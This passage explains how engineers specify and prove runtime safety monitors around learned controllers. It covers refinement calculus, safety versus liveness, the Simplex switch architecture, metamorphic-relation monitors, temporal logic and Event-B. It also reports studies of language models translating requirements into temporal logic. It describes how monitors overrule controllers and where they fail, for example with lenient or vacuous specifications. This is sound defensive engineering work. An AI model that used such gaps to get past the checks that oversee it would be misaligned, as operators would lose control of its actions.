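# Specifying safety monitors around learned controllers by stepwise refinement

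## Specifications, refinement and the monitored controller

Stepwise refinement is a way of developing software, or a model of a whole system, in small stages. The developer begins with a precise statement of what the system may do, adds detail at each stage, and proves that the new version does nothing the previous one ruled out. In runtime monitoring, a small program watches a larger one as it runs and intervenes when something is about to go wrong. Engineers combine the two techniques when they want to use a component that they cannot prove correct. Increasingly that component is a learned controller, meaning one trained on data, such as a neural network that drives a car or a language model that calls software tools. They put a monitor around the controller and use refinement to work out what the monitor has to check and to prove that checking it is enough.

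A direct proof about the learned controller would be better where one is feasible. Researchers have verified some neural network controllers, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe scalability problems for large foundation models, which include language models.

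### States, behaviours and specifications

A state records everything that matters about a system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. A behaviour is a sequence of states. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, use infinite sequences and treat a program that finishes as repeating its last state for ever. They define a property as a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. A specification is then a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable, without any description of how to produce them.

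*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) specifies a program that finds a position in an array at which a given value occurs, assuming there is one. If the array is 4, 7, 2, 7 and the value is 7, positions 1 and 3 are both correct, counting from zero. Their implementation starts at zero and moves right until it meets the value, so it always returns 1. A program that searched from the other end would return 3. The specification's author left the choice open on purpose, having no reason to prefer either answer, because the programmer might have one.

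Refinement is the relation between the two: every behaviour of the detailed version is one that the abstract version allows. Morgan and colleagues write $P \sqsubseteq Q$ for "Q refines P" and define it through guarantees. Let $wp(P, R)$ be the weakest condition on the starting state under which $P$ is certain to finish with $R$ true. Then

$$P \sqsubseteq Q \quad\text{when}\quad wp(P,R) \Rightarrow wp(Q,R) \text{ for every } R,$$

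so anything a user could rely on from $P$, the user can rely on from $Q$. Suppose $P$ may halve a number if it is even, may divide it by three if it is a multiple of three, and picks freely if both apply. Suppose $Q$ halves even numbers and divides all others by three, rounding down. Given 6, $P$ yields 3 or 2 and $Q$ always yields 3. Given 7, $P$ comes with no guarantee at all, not even that it will finish, whereas $Q$ returns 2. $Q$ refines $P$, because it has fewer options where $P$ had several and does something definite where $P$ could have done anything.

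A developer can remove so many options that the specification requires an impossible result. Such a specification refines every other, because it has no behaviour that could break a rule. Morgan and colleagues call it a miracle, and no code can implement it. Checking refinement alone will not reveal the mistake, so the developer also has to check that the specification still allows some behaviour.

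Most of the proofs that matter for monitors rest on an invariant, which is a condition that holds in the starting state and that every step preserves. By induction it then holds in every state the system reaches. The requirement that every step preserve it is stricter than it looks. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no use of the brakes will keep that true. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the constraint at this moment, $C_A$, from a smaller set $C_S$ that the system never leaves once it is inside:

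$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0, \qquad C_S \subseteq C_A.$$

For the car, $C_S$ contains the states with enough road left to stop. How much road is enough depends on the brakes and on the controller that operates them, so a state can only be called safe with respect to a given controller.

### How refinement steps became provable

Edsger Dijkstra proposed in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) that programmers should control how they produce a program so that it comes out correct, instead of writing it first and proving it correct afterwards. His *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) include an early worked example of composing a program step by step. In 1971, Niklaus Wirth described programming as a series of design decisions, each of which breaks a task into subtasks or data into simpler structures.

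In this early form a programmer judged each step by inspecting it carefully. Ralph-Johan Back's doctoral thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), addressed the weakness of relying on inspection. Back (1980) writes in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, the revised version of the thesis, that real steps are often far from trivial, and that intuition is unreliable for judging changes to a program's data structures or flow of control. He gave a formal system that reduces each step to one formula, and the step is correct exactly when that formula has a proof. (Later writers call such formulas proof obligations.) To handle loops he needed an unusual logic with infinitely long formulas, because "the loop ends correctly" means that it ends correctly after no rounds, or after one, or after two, and so on. His refinement relation is also transitive,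 so if each version in a chain $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$ refines the one before, the final program $S_n$ refines the original specification $S_0$, and nobody has to compare the two directly.

Carroll Morgan and others at Oxford developed a closely related method, the refinement calculus, and credit Back with the first step. They took the small programming language of Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) and added specifications as ordinary statements, so a half-finished design is itself a program, though no computer can run it yet. They also proved that refining part of a program refines the whole program. A team can therefore divide a specification among its members and trust that the parts will fit together.

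### Safety and liveness

Specifications of behaviour contain two sorts of demand, and a monitor copes with them very differently. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made both exact. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a behaviour $\sigma$. A property $P$ is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it:

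$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\, \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car stops at the mark" combines the safety property that the car never passes the mark with the liveness property that it eventually comes to rest there. An invariant establishes the safety part, while the liveness part needs a well-foundedness argument, such as one based on a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

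A monitor sees only a finite beginning of a system's behaviour. This is enough to detect a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property, because a car that has sat in traffic for an hour may still reach the mark. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a mechanism that watches a program run and can only respond by halting it cannot enforce anything beyond safety properties. Engineers can partly get around this limit by setting a deadline. "Reaches the mark within two minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation once two minutes have passed, although detecting it does not get the car to the mark.

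To enforce even a safety property, a monitor must be able to prevent the bad step as well as recognise it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that an enforcement mechanism can block from those it can only observe, and show that what is enforceable depends on which actions it can block. A monitor in a car can block a command to accelerate, but it can only observe the car in front braking. A security monitor can halt the program it monitors, but a car keeps moving when its software stops, so its monitor needs another controller to hand over to.

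### The Simplex architecture

The usual answer is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early paper on it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange items, never add, change or delete them. A single pass then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort is used instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, even a person.

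Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. In Sha's solution, the system checks only whether the plant (the physical or digital thing under control, together with its surroundings) would still be recoverable after the command. If it would, the system accepts the command. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler secondary controller, based on control laws from the older 747, can handle.

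A Simplex system has three parts besides the plant. The learned controller (the "advanced" controller in much of the literature) is designed to meet all the designers' goals, including comfort and progress. The fallback controller, or "baseline" controller, is designed for safety and may do poorly on the other goals. The switch, or "decision module", determines which controller acts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classic form, in which engineers certify the switch and the fallback controller in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified.

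1. Sensors report the plant's current state $x_i$ to both controllers and to the switch.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller has its own ready.
3. The switch works out where the learned controller's command could take the plant by the next cycle. If the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from every such state, the switch lets the command through. If not, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.
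4. The plant receives a single command $u_i$ and moves to the state $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$, where $w_i$ stands for disturbances such as wind.

In step 3, checking only that the next state is acceptable would not be enough. Physical systems have inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, and by then it may be too late to correct course. The car two feet from the wall, for example, was still in an acceptable state. The switch can also return control to the high-performance controller, as it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the system is safe and stable again.

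The safety proof for such a system is short. It assumes that the plant starts in $C_S$, that the fallback controller can keep it there from any state in $C_S$ under any disturbance, and that the switch passes a learned command only when the next state is certain to lie in $C_S$. It follows by induction that the plant never leaves $C_S$. None of these assumptions depends on how the learned controller computes its commands. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the safety proof, and that the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

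The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system of this general kind rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The guarantee still depends on some assumptions. Faults in the learned controller must not be able to corrupt the switch or the fallback controller, and both must get their computing time even if the learned controller hangs. The function $f$ must describe the real plant well enough, since a large discrepancy voids the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

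Mehmood and colleagues shorten the list of trusted parts further by leaving the fallback controller unproved as well. In each cycle, the fallback controller extends the learned controller's command into a complete plan, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. The switch tests this plan against the model of the plant. If the plan stays safe forever, the switch stores it and carries out its first command; if not, the switch continues with the plan it stored earlier. The system is safe whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the switch never accepts an unsafe one. In a case study with fifteen F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision, while the same networks inside the architecture kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart. The architecture requires much more computation in every cycle.

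They also concede that safety alone is trivial, because a switch that rejected every new plan would satisfy the theorem. So they prove a second theorem, which shows that the learned controller's command reaches the plant at every step if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback controller and switch are as good as possible. These conditions are demanding. A real switch has to be cautious, so it will sometimes overrule a command that would have been safe.

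Zheng and colleagues, whose proposals for foundation models build on Simplex, describe the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller provides the capability, while conditions that someone else has specified and proved determine whether its commands take effect.

A car that must stop at a marked point shows how refinement produces those conditions. The example is the last stage of pulling over to the side of a road in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024). A learned controller drives, and a fallback controller can do little more than hold the car's speed and then brake. The car must never overrun the mark, so the distance left must always be at least its braking distance. The first model contains only the car's position and speed and the rule that each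 step must respect this condition. Later models add the two controllers and the switch, and each is proved to refine the one before. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the learned controller's behaviour arbitrary within the limits the first model sets on every step, including the maximum acceleration. Several outcomes are therefore open, as they were in the array search before anyone had chosen an end to start from. Here, though, the network makes the choice instead of a programmer, and makes it in every cycle while the car is moving, so the proof has to cover any choice within those limits.

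## Writing a specification for behaviour nobody can fully define

The stopping car is easy to specify because "the distance left is at least the braking distance" is an inequality between two numbers. A traffic-sign recogniser, which names the sign in a camera image, is much harder to specify. A driver can tell at once whether its answer is right, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a stop sign. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same difficulty in specifying that an image contains a car. In practice, the training data serve as the specification. No one can collect every possible image, so the data always leave gaps, and safety then depends on the assumption that the right answer varies smoothly between the examples.

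### Relations between right answers

*Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems* (Hoang, Sato and colleagues, 2018) begins by separating what a program does from what it ought to do. Let $I$ be the set of sign images and $O$ the set of signs. The program is a relation $p \subseteq I \times O$ containing every input-output pair it may produce. The paper uses a relation because a program that keeps learning may give different answers to the same image. The ideal specification $s \subseteq I \times O$ contains the correct pairs, so an answer $o$ to an image $i$ is wrong exactly when $(i,o) \notin s$. A developer could define $s$ completely for a program that finds shortest paths in a graph, but for the sign recogniser the model specifies only that $s$ relates images to signs.

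People do know some facts about $s$, however. Sharpening an image does not change which sign it shows, so the correct answers for the original and the sharpened copy must be the same. A metamorphic relation is a fact of this form. It consists of an input relation $m$ and an output relation $n$ such that

$$(i_1,o_1)\in s \;\wedge\; (i_2,o_2)\in s \;\wedge\; m(i_1,i_2) \;\Rightarrow\; n(o_1,o_2).$$

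For sharpening, $m(i_1,i_2)$ holds when $i_2$ is the sharpened version of $i_1$, and $n$ is equality. Other cases need a looser $n$. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), for example, one possible $m$ adds ten years to a patient's age, and $n$ requires only that the output, such as a predicted risk, not drop by more than a small tolerance. Equality is also too strict for object detectors, according to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), because small shifts in the detected positions would cause many false alarms.

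Suppose the recogniser reads the original image as a speed limit of 50 and the sharpened copy as 80. If both answers were correct, the metamorphic relation would make them equal. They differ, so at least one is wrong:

$$(i_1,o_1)\in p \wedge (i_2,o_2)\in p \wedge m(i_1,i_2) \wedge \neg n(o_1,o_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (i_1,o_1)\notin s \,\vee\, (i_2,o_2)\notin s.$$

If a recogniser reads two versions of the same speed sign as 50 and 80, at least one answer is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Both are wrong if the sign is a 30, as it may be. Agreement proves even less, since a recogniser that reads both versions of a 50 sign as 80 passes the test.

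Software testers began using metamorphic relations around 2001 for programs whose correct output they could not work out in advance. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) proposed applying them to programs in use. Hoang and colleagues later showed how to derive the runtime check by refinement.

### From an abstract error to a running check

The models are written in Event-B, a notation that describes a system as a set of variables and a set of events that change them. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it may occur. When a developer refines an event, the new guard must imply the old one.

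The abstract model has two events. The event "normal" may occur whenever the program produces a pair $(i,o)$. The event "error" also needs a set $E$ of input-output pairs that meets three conditions:

$$E \subseteq p, \qquad (i,o)\in E, \qquad \exists (x,y)\in E:\ (x,y)\notin s.$$

In words, the program has produced a group of answers that includes the current one, and at least one answer in the group is wrong. No monitor could evaluate the last condition, because it contains $s$. The refined event therefore uses only a second image $i_2$ with $m(i,i_2)$, the program's answer $o_2$ to it, and the observation that $n(o,o_2)$ fails, all of which a monitor can obtain. The developer also has to state what $E$ corresponds to in the refined event, which here is the set $\{(i,o),(i_2,o_2)\}$. The first two conditions then follow immediately, and the third is the implication proved above. Each further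 metamorphic relation gives another event that refines "error" in the same way.

The resulting monitor, which Hoang and colleagues call a policing function, transforms each input, runs the recogniser again on the transformed copy, and compares the two answers. The refinement proof guarantees that whenever the monitor raises an alarm, at least one of the answers is wrong. It does not guarantee an alarm for every wrong answer. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the abstract model, which allows "normal" for wrong answers too.

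The guarantee also depends on the metamorphic relation being true of $s$, which the model assumes as an axiom. If the axiom is false, the proof still succeeds but the alarms are unreliable. *DeepTest* (2017) tested networks that steer cars and found that images violating its relation gave steering angles much further from the human labels than the original images did. Violations were a useful sign of error. But some transformations, such as rotating the image, can change the correct steering angle, so a violation need not be a mistake. Relations based on traffic rules can also be false. *AutoMT* (2025) used language models to extract such relations and reports that human experts endorsed 93.3% of those from German rules and 94.4% of those from Californian rules. The few that remain would be false axioms.

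Hoang and colleagues describe their work as theoretical. They modelled a sign recogniser and a shortest-path program, and left experiments on standard image collections and speed measurements for later. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) evaluated the general idea, without the formal development, in *MarMot*, which monitors networks that steer from camera images. They tested it on a small physical car and in simulation. The most effective of their five relations mirrors the image, which should reverse the steering angle. If the network outputs $\theta$ for the image and $\theta'$ for its mirror image, the score is $|\theta + \theta'|$, which is zero when the two angles are consistent. The monitor smooths the score over ten images and raises an alarm if the result is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps.

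On the physical car, the mirror relation raised an alarm in every recording where a deliberately damaged network drove off the track. Where image distortions caused the failure, it detected 35% of cases on one circuit and 65% on the other. In normal driving, its false-alarm rate was zero on the first circuit and 10% on the second. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that much of the gap between the two sorts of failure is due to how long the monitor had to react. The car took an average of 20 to 40 seconds to leave the track with a damaged network, but only 5 to 7 seconds with distorted images.

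Ayerdi and colleagues accept that the network may be right about the original image and wrong only about the mirrored one. They argue that a large disagreement between the two answers still shows that the network is unreliable on images of this sort. This is a sensible reason to hand control to a fallback controller, but it does not prove that the network's current command is bad.

### Temporal logic

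A metamorphic relation compares answers to related inputs. Requirements on driving usually concern order and timing, for which engineers use temporal logics. The most common is linear temporal logic (LTL). Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give its standard definition. The author of a specification first chooses atomic propositions, such as "the car is near the stop line", each of which is true or false in any given state. Formulas combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written $\rightarrow$), together with temporal operators:

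- $X\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $F\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it ("until").

Take the requirement "Whenever the car is within 20 metres of the stop line, it must slow to 5 metres per second or less within two seconds." With one step per second, it becomes

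$$G\big(\mathit{near} \rightarrow (\mathit{slow} \vee X\,\mathit{slow} \vee XX\,\mathit{slow})\big).$$

Here someone has already turned distance and speed into the propositions *near* and *slow*, so the formula cannot distinguish a car that just manages the limit from one that manages it easily. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with the measurements themselves. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, define its basic statements as inequalities $\mu \ge 0$, where $\mu$ is a function of the signals, and attach a time interval to each temporal operator. If $d$ is the distance to the line and $v$ the speed, the same requirement over a period of $T$ seconds is

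$$G_{[0,T]}\big(20-d \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,(5-v \ge 0)\big).$$

Besides a true-or-false verdict, STL has a numerical one called robustness, written $\rho$. For a basic statement it is the value of $\mu$ at that moment, so a speed of 4 gives $5-v$ a robustness of 1. The other cases follow from a few rules:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi\wedge\psi)=\min(\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)=\max(-\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)).$$

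$F$ takes the largest value within its interval and $G$ takes the smallest. A positive result means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative result means it does not.

Suppose the car approaches the line at 10 metres per second and brakes steadily. The table shows the formula's value only at seconds 0, 1 and 2 ($T=2$), because each value also depends on the two seconds that follow.

| Second | Distance $d$ | Speed $v$ | $d-20$ | Largest $5-v$ in this and the next two seconds | Larger of the two |
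|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 10 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| 1 | 19 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | −8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | | | |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | | | |

The robustness of the whole formula is the smallest number in the last column, 1. It comes from second 1, when the car has just entered the 20-metre zone and has two seconds to slow down. The car slows to 4 metres per second, 1 below the limit. If it had slowed only to 5.5 by second 3 and stayed at that speed, the robustness would have been −0.5. For this formula, a robustness of 1 also means that the verdict stays the same as long as the measurement error in every distance and speed is less than 1. Because the calculation compares metres with metres per second, engineers often rescale the signals before they rely on the number.

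### What a finite run can settle

A monitor can give a verdict on an LTL formula once every possible continuation of the run satisfies it or every one violates it. The only possible verdict for $G\,\neg\mathit{crash}$ is violation, and the only one for $F\,\mathit{arrived}$ is satisfaction. The formula $\neg\mathit{go}\;U\;\mathit{green}$, which forbids the car from going before the light is green, can receive either verdict.

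For some formulas no verdict is ever possible. $GF\,\mathit{centred}$ requires the car to return to the centre of its lane again and again, for ever. Whatever the car has done so far, it may do this from now on, or it may never be centred again. A formula $\varphi$ is monitorable if a run can never reach a point after which a verdict is impossible:

$$\forall u\,\exists v:\ \big(\forall w:\ uvw \models \varphi\big)\ \text{or}\ \big(\forall w:\ uvw \not\models \varphi\big),$$

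where $u$ and $v$ are finite sequences, $w$ is infinite, and $\models$ means "satisfies". This covers more than the safety properties of the previous section. $F\,\mathit{arrived}$ is a liveness property and is monitorable, because arriving would settle it. But it is of little use to a monitor that has to intervene, since the only verdict it can ever produce is the good news.

The common requirement $G(\mathit{request} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{response})$ is not monitorable, because an unanswered request may still receive a response and a later request may never receive one. Replacing $F$ with $F_{[0,b]}$ adds a deadline and makes the formula a safety property, which is monitorable.

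Even then, the verdict may come too late to help. In the stop-line example, a monitor that waited for the formula to fail at second 1 would not detect the failure until second 3, when the car would be about 7 metres from the line. To prevent the violation, a monitor needs the recoverability test of a Simplex switch instead.

### Wrong specifications with correct proofs

A proof shows that a system meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the proof succeeds.

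One problem is vacuity, where a formula holds only because its condition is never true. Suppose the stop-line formula is written for distances in metres but the sensor reports centimetres. The condition $20-d \ge 0$ is true only in the last 20 centimetres. If the car always stops half a metre short of the line, the condition is never true, and the formula holds however fast the car approaches. To check for this, a developer can ask the proof tool for a reachable state in which the condition is true, or replace the second half of the formula with "false" and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the speed limit played no part in the proof. A running monitor can also count how often the condition has been true.

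Tools can detect some empty formulas automatically. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a translator from English to LTL that rejects any formula satisfied by every sequence or by none. A contradictory formula corresponds to the "miracle" of the refinement calculus. The stop-line formula would pass the translator's test despite the centimetres, since some sequences satisfy it and others do not. Its fault is a mismatch with the sensor, which cannot be detected from the formula alone.

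Another fault is omission, where the specification has no rule against something dangerous. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give a real example. A requirement allowed operators to override an automatic mode manually except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini translated it as

$$G\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow X\,p\big),$$

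where $a$ means that the automatic mode is active, $e$ and $h$ stand for the two conditions, and $p$ means that the override is permitted. The formula requires the override to be available in ordinary circumstances. When $e$ or $h$ is true, the left-hand side is false, so the implication is true whatever $p$ is. A system that always permitted the override would satisfy it. The prohibition, $G((e \vee h) \rightarrow X\,\neg p)$, is missing.

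A simple check is to write down a few runs that the specification ought to reject, such as one with EMCON active and the override permitted, and see whether it does. For a whole system, engineers carry out a hazard analysis: they list what could go wrong and how badly, and then write requirements to deal with it. A reviewer can take each hazard on the list and look for the formula that covers it. This finds gaps between the list and the formulas, but the list may have gaps of its own. As the National Academies point out, a vehicle on public roads will meet objects and situations that nobody foresaw. (Developers also leave failures out on purpose, to add them in a later refinement step, but then they know what is missing.)

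A specification can also depend on something the monitor cannot observe. "The car stops at every stop sign" translates easily into $G(\mathit{sign} \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,\mathit{stopped})$, which allows five seconds, and a proof may treat *sign* as a variable of the model. But the real monitor has only the recogniser's report, so it will miss any sign the recogniser misses. The specification's author can check for this problem by writing down how the monitor will compute each proposition from its actual inputs. Where this is impossible, the author has to choose a different proposition, such as "the recogniser reports a sign", and state as an assumption how the report may differ from the world. Hoang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the unknowable $s$ with a comparison of two answers.

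These assumptions matter most for systems with learned perception. Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements concern objects and distances, while the sensors deliver pixels. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system designed only for freeways in daylight and good weather. It needs a detector for those conditions, and a detector that uses machine learning to recognise fog will sometimes be wrong about whether the system should be operating. Monitors that receive only images need different methods, which a later section covers.

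### Requirements translated by language models

Most people who know how a system should behave cannot write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements from English. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas. They then had a language model break each requirement into a tree of smaller parts and used fixed rules to turn the tree into linear temporal logic, which raised accuracy to 88.4%.

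Later studies used newer models and a wide range of tasks.

| Study | Requirements | Translator | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace, to LTL | GPT-4o alone | 44% |
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace, to LTL | Language model with fixed rules | 88.4% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Thirteen technical domains, to LTL | Their own trained system | 28% |
| Ye and colleagues | Engineering signals, to STL | Claude Opus 4.7 and their own 4-billion-parameter model | 53% each |
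| Newcomb and Ochoa | Fifteen from real software documents, to LTL | Six general models, first attempt | 63–83% |
| Schön and colleagues | Commands for a mine rover, to LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |
| Schön and colleagues | Instructions for a mobile robot, to LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% |
| Schön and colleagues | Deeply nested formulas, to LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |

GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 on each of the last three tasks. The rows are hard to compare because the studies differ in how difficult their requirements are and how they score answers. When Ye and colleagues had people judge a sample of translations by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53% for English, compared with 26% under strict automatic matching against the reference formulas.

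The choice of propositions probably explains some of the spread. The mine rover has a fixed list of 36, and the model only has to combine them. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models invent their own, and badly formed propositions were one of the most common faults, with 29 cases among 450 formulas. They suggest supplying the propositions in advance. STL adds more chances for error because the translator also has to handle numbers and units. In an example from Ye and colleagues, "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" have to become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second.

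Very few of the wrong formulas look wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 2 with incorrect syntax, 32 that left out part of the requirement, and 23 that could be true when the system was violating it. Automatic checks for empty formulas also miss many wrong ones. In Quansah and Bonnah's system, 86% of the formulas passed such a check, about three times as many as had the intended meaning.

Errors that make a formula too lenient are harder to notice than errors that make it too strict. GPT-4o left out an "eventually" in one of the aerospace requirements, so its formula required a navigation system to produce its output immediately instead of after some delay. Because that formula is too strict, a correct design will fail the proof or the monitor will raise false alarms, and someone will investigate. A formula with a missing clause is too lenient, so the proof is easier, the monitor raises fewer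 alarms, and nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake. Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers trace every generated formula back to its requirement and compare it with the system's behaviour, in addition to checking its syntax, types and satisfiability.

Sometimes the reference answer is open to question too. Under another of the aerospace requirements, a navigation system must use a weighted average of two modules' readings *unless* it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Ma and colleagues use $U$ ("until") in their reference formula and count GPT-4o's version, which has no "until", as wrong. But $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to happen eventually. Under a strict reading, a flight that correctly uses the average throughout because neither exception occurs violates the reference formula, though the English requirement does not forbid such a flight. LTL's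 "weak until" operator allows for this case. A tool can show that the two versions differ, but the engineers who wrote the requirement have to decide which one they meant.

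## Refining a switching monitor step by step

The specification for the car that must stop at a mark is one inequality. A working monitor needs a switch, a fallback controller that brakes at the right moment, and a rule for handing over control early enough. Kobayashi and colleagues started from the inequality and added these parts in two refinement steps. They worked in Event-B, the notation of variables and guarded events used earlier for the sign recogniser. They found the handover rule by trying to complete a proof.

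### Machines, events and proof obligations

*An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* (Hoang, 2013) divides a model into a context and a machine. The context contains constants, such as the position of the mark and the car's maximum acceleration, and axioms about them. The machine contains variables, invariants and events. An event has a guard $G(p,v)$ and an action $Q(p,v,v')$, where $v$ and $v'$ are the variables before and after the event, and $p$ stands for parameters that can take any value the guard permits. If several events could occur, or the guard permits several values of $p$, the model does not specify which is chosen.

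Take a machine with one variable $x$, the position of a car on a 100-metre track, and the invariant $x \le 100$. Its only event, *advance*, picks a distance $p$ with $0 \le p \le 100-x$ and sets $x' = x+p$. The developer has to prove that every event preserves the invariant $I$:

$$I(v)\wedge G(p,v)\wedge Q(p,v,v') \;\Rightarrow\; I(v') \qquad\text{(invariant preservation)}$$

Here the proof takes one line, because the guard already limits $p$ to the track that remains. A separate obligation covers the starting state.

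Now suppose the real car has a sensor that measures the distance left, so the developer replaces $x$ with a new variable $d$. The refined machine needs a gluing invariant $J(v,w)$, which relates the old variables $v$ to the new variables $w$. In this case it is $d = 100-x$. The refined event picks $p$ with $0\le p\le d$ and $p \le 15$, because this car cannot cover more than 15 metres in one cycle, and sets $d' = d-p$. If $H$ is the new guard and $R$ the new action, the developer has to prove two more formulas:

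$$I(v)\wedge J(v,w)\wedge H(p,w) \;\Rightarrow\; G(p,v) \qquad\text{(guard strengthening)}$$

$$I(v)\wedge J(v,w)\wedge H(p,w)\wedge R(p,w,w') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists v':\; Q(p,v,v')\wedge J(v',w') \qquad\text{(simulation)}$$

Guard strengthening means that the refined event can occur only where the abstract event could. Simulation means that the abstract machine could have made a matching move, which keeps the two sets of variables related by $J$. For example, if the car is at 40 metres and advances 11, $d$ falls from 60 to 49 and the matching move takes $x$ from 40 to 51. If the developer had mistakenly written $d' = d+p$, $d$ would rise to 71, but the abstract event would still take $x$ to 51. These values are not related by $J$, so the proof would fail.

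A refinement may also add new events. They have no abstract counterpart, so the developer proves that they leave the old variables unchanged.

In the stopping model, each machine keeps all the variables of the previous machine and adds some of its own. Simulation is then trivial for any event that keeps its old action, and the hard proof obligations are invariant preservation and guard strengthening.

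### The driving rules behind the inequality

The stopping rule belongs to responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a family of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving a car safe by how many miles it has driven. They calculated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatal accident per billion hours, and start again if its planning software changed.

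RSS formalises the legal duty of care, under which a car should never cause an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Two of its five informal rules are "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". The aim was not to prove that a car will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from hitting it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the approach more as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked than as a way to drive.

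The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b$. The rear car needs a gap of

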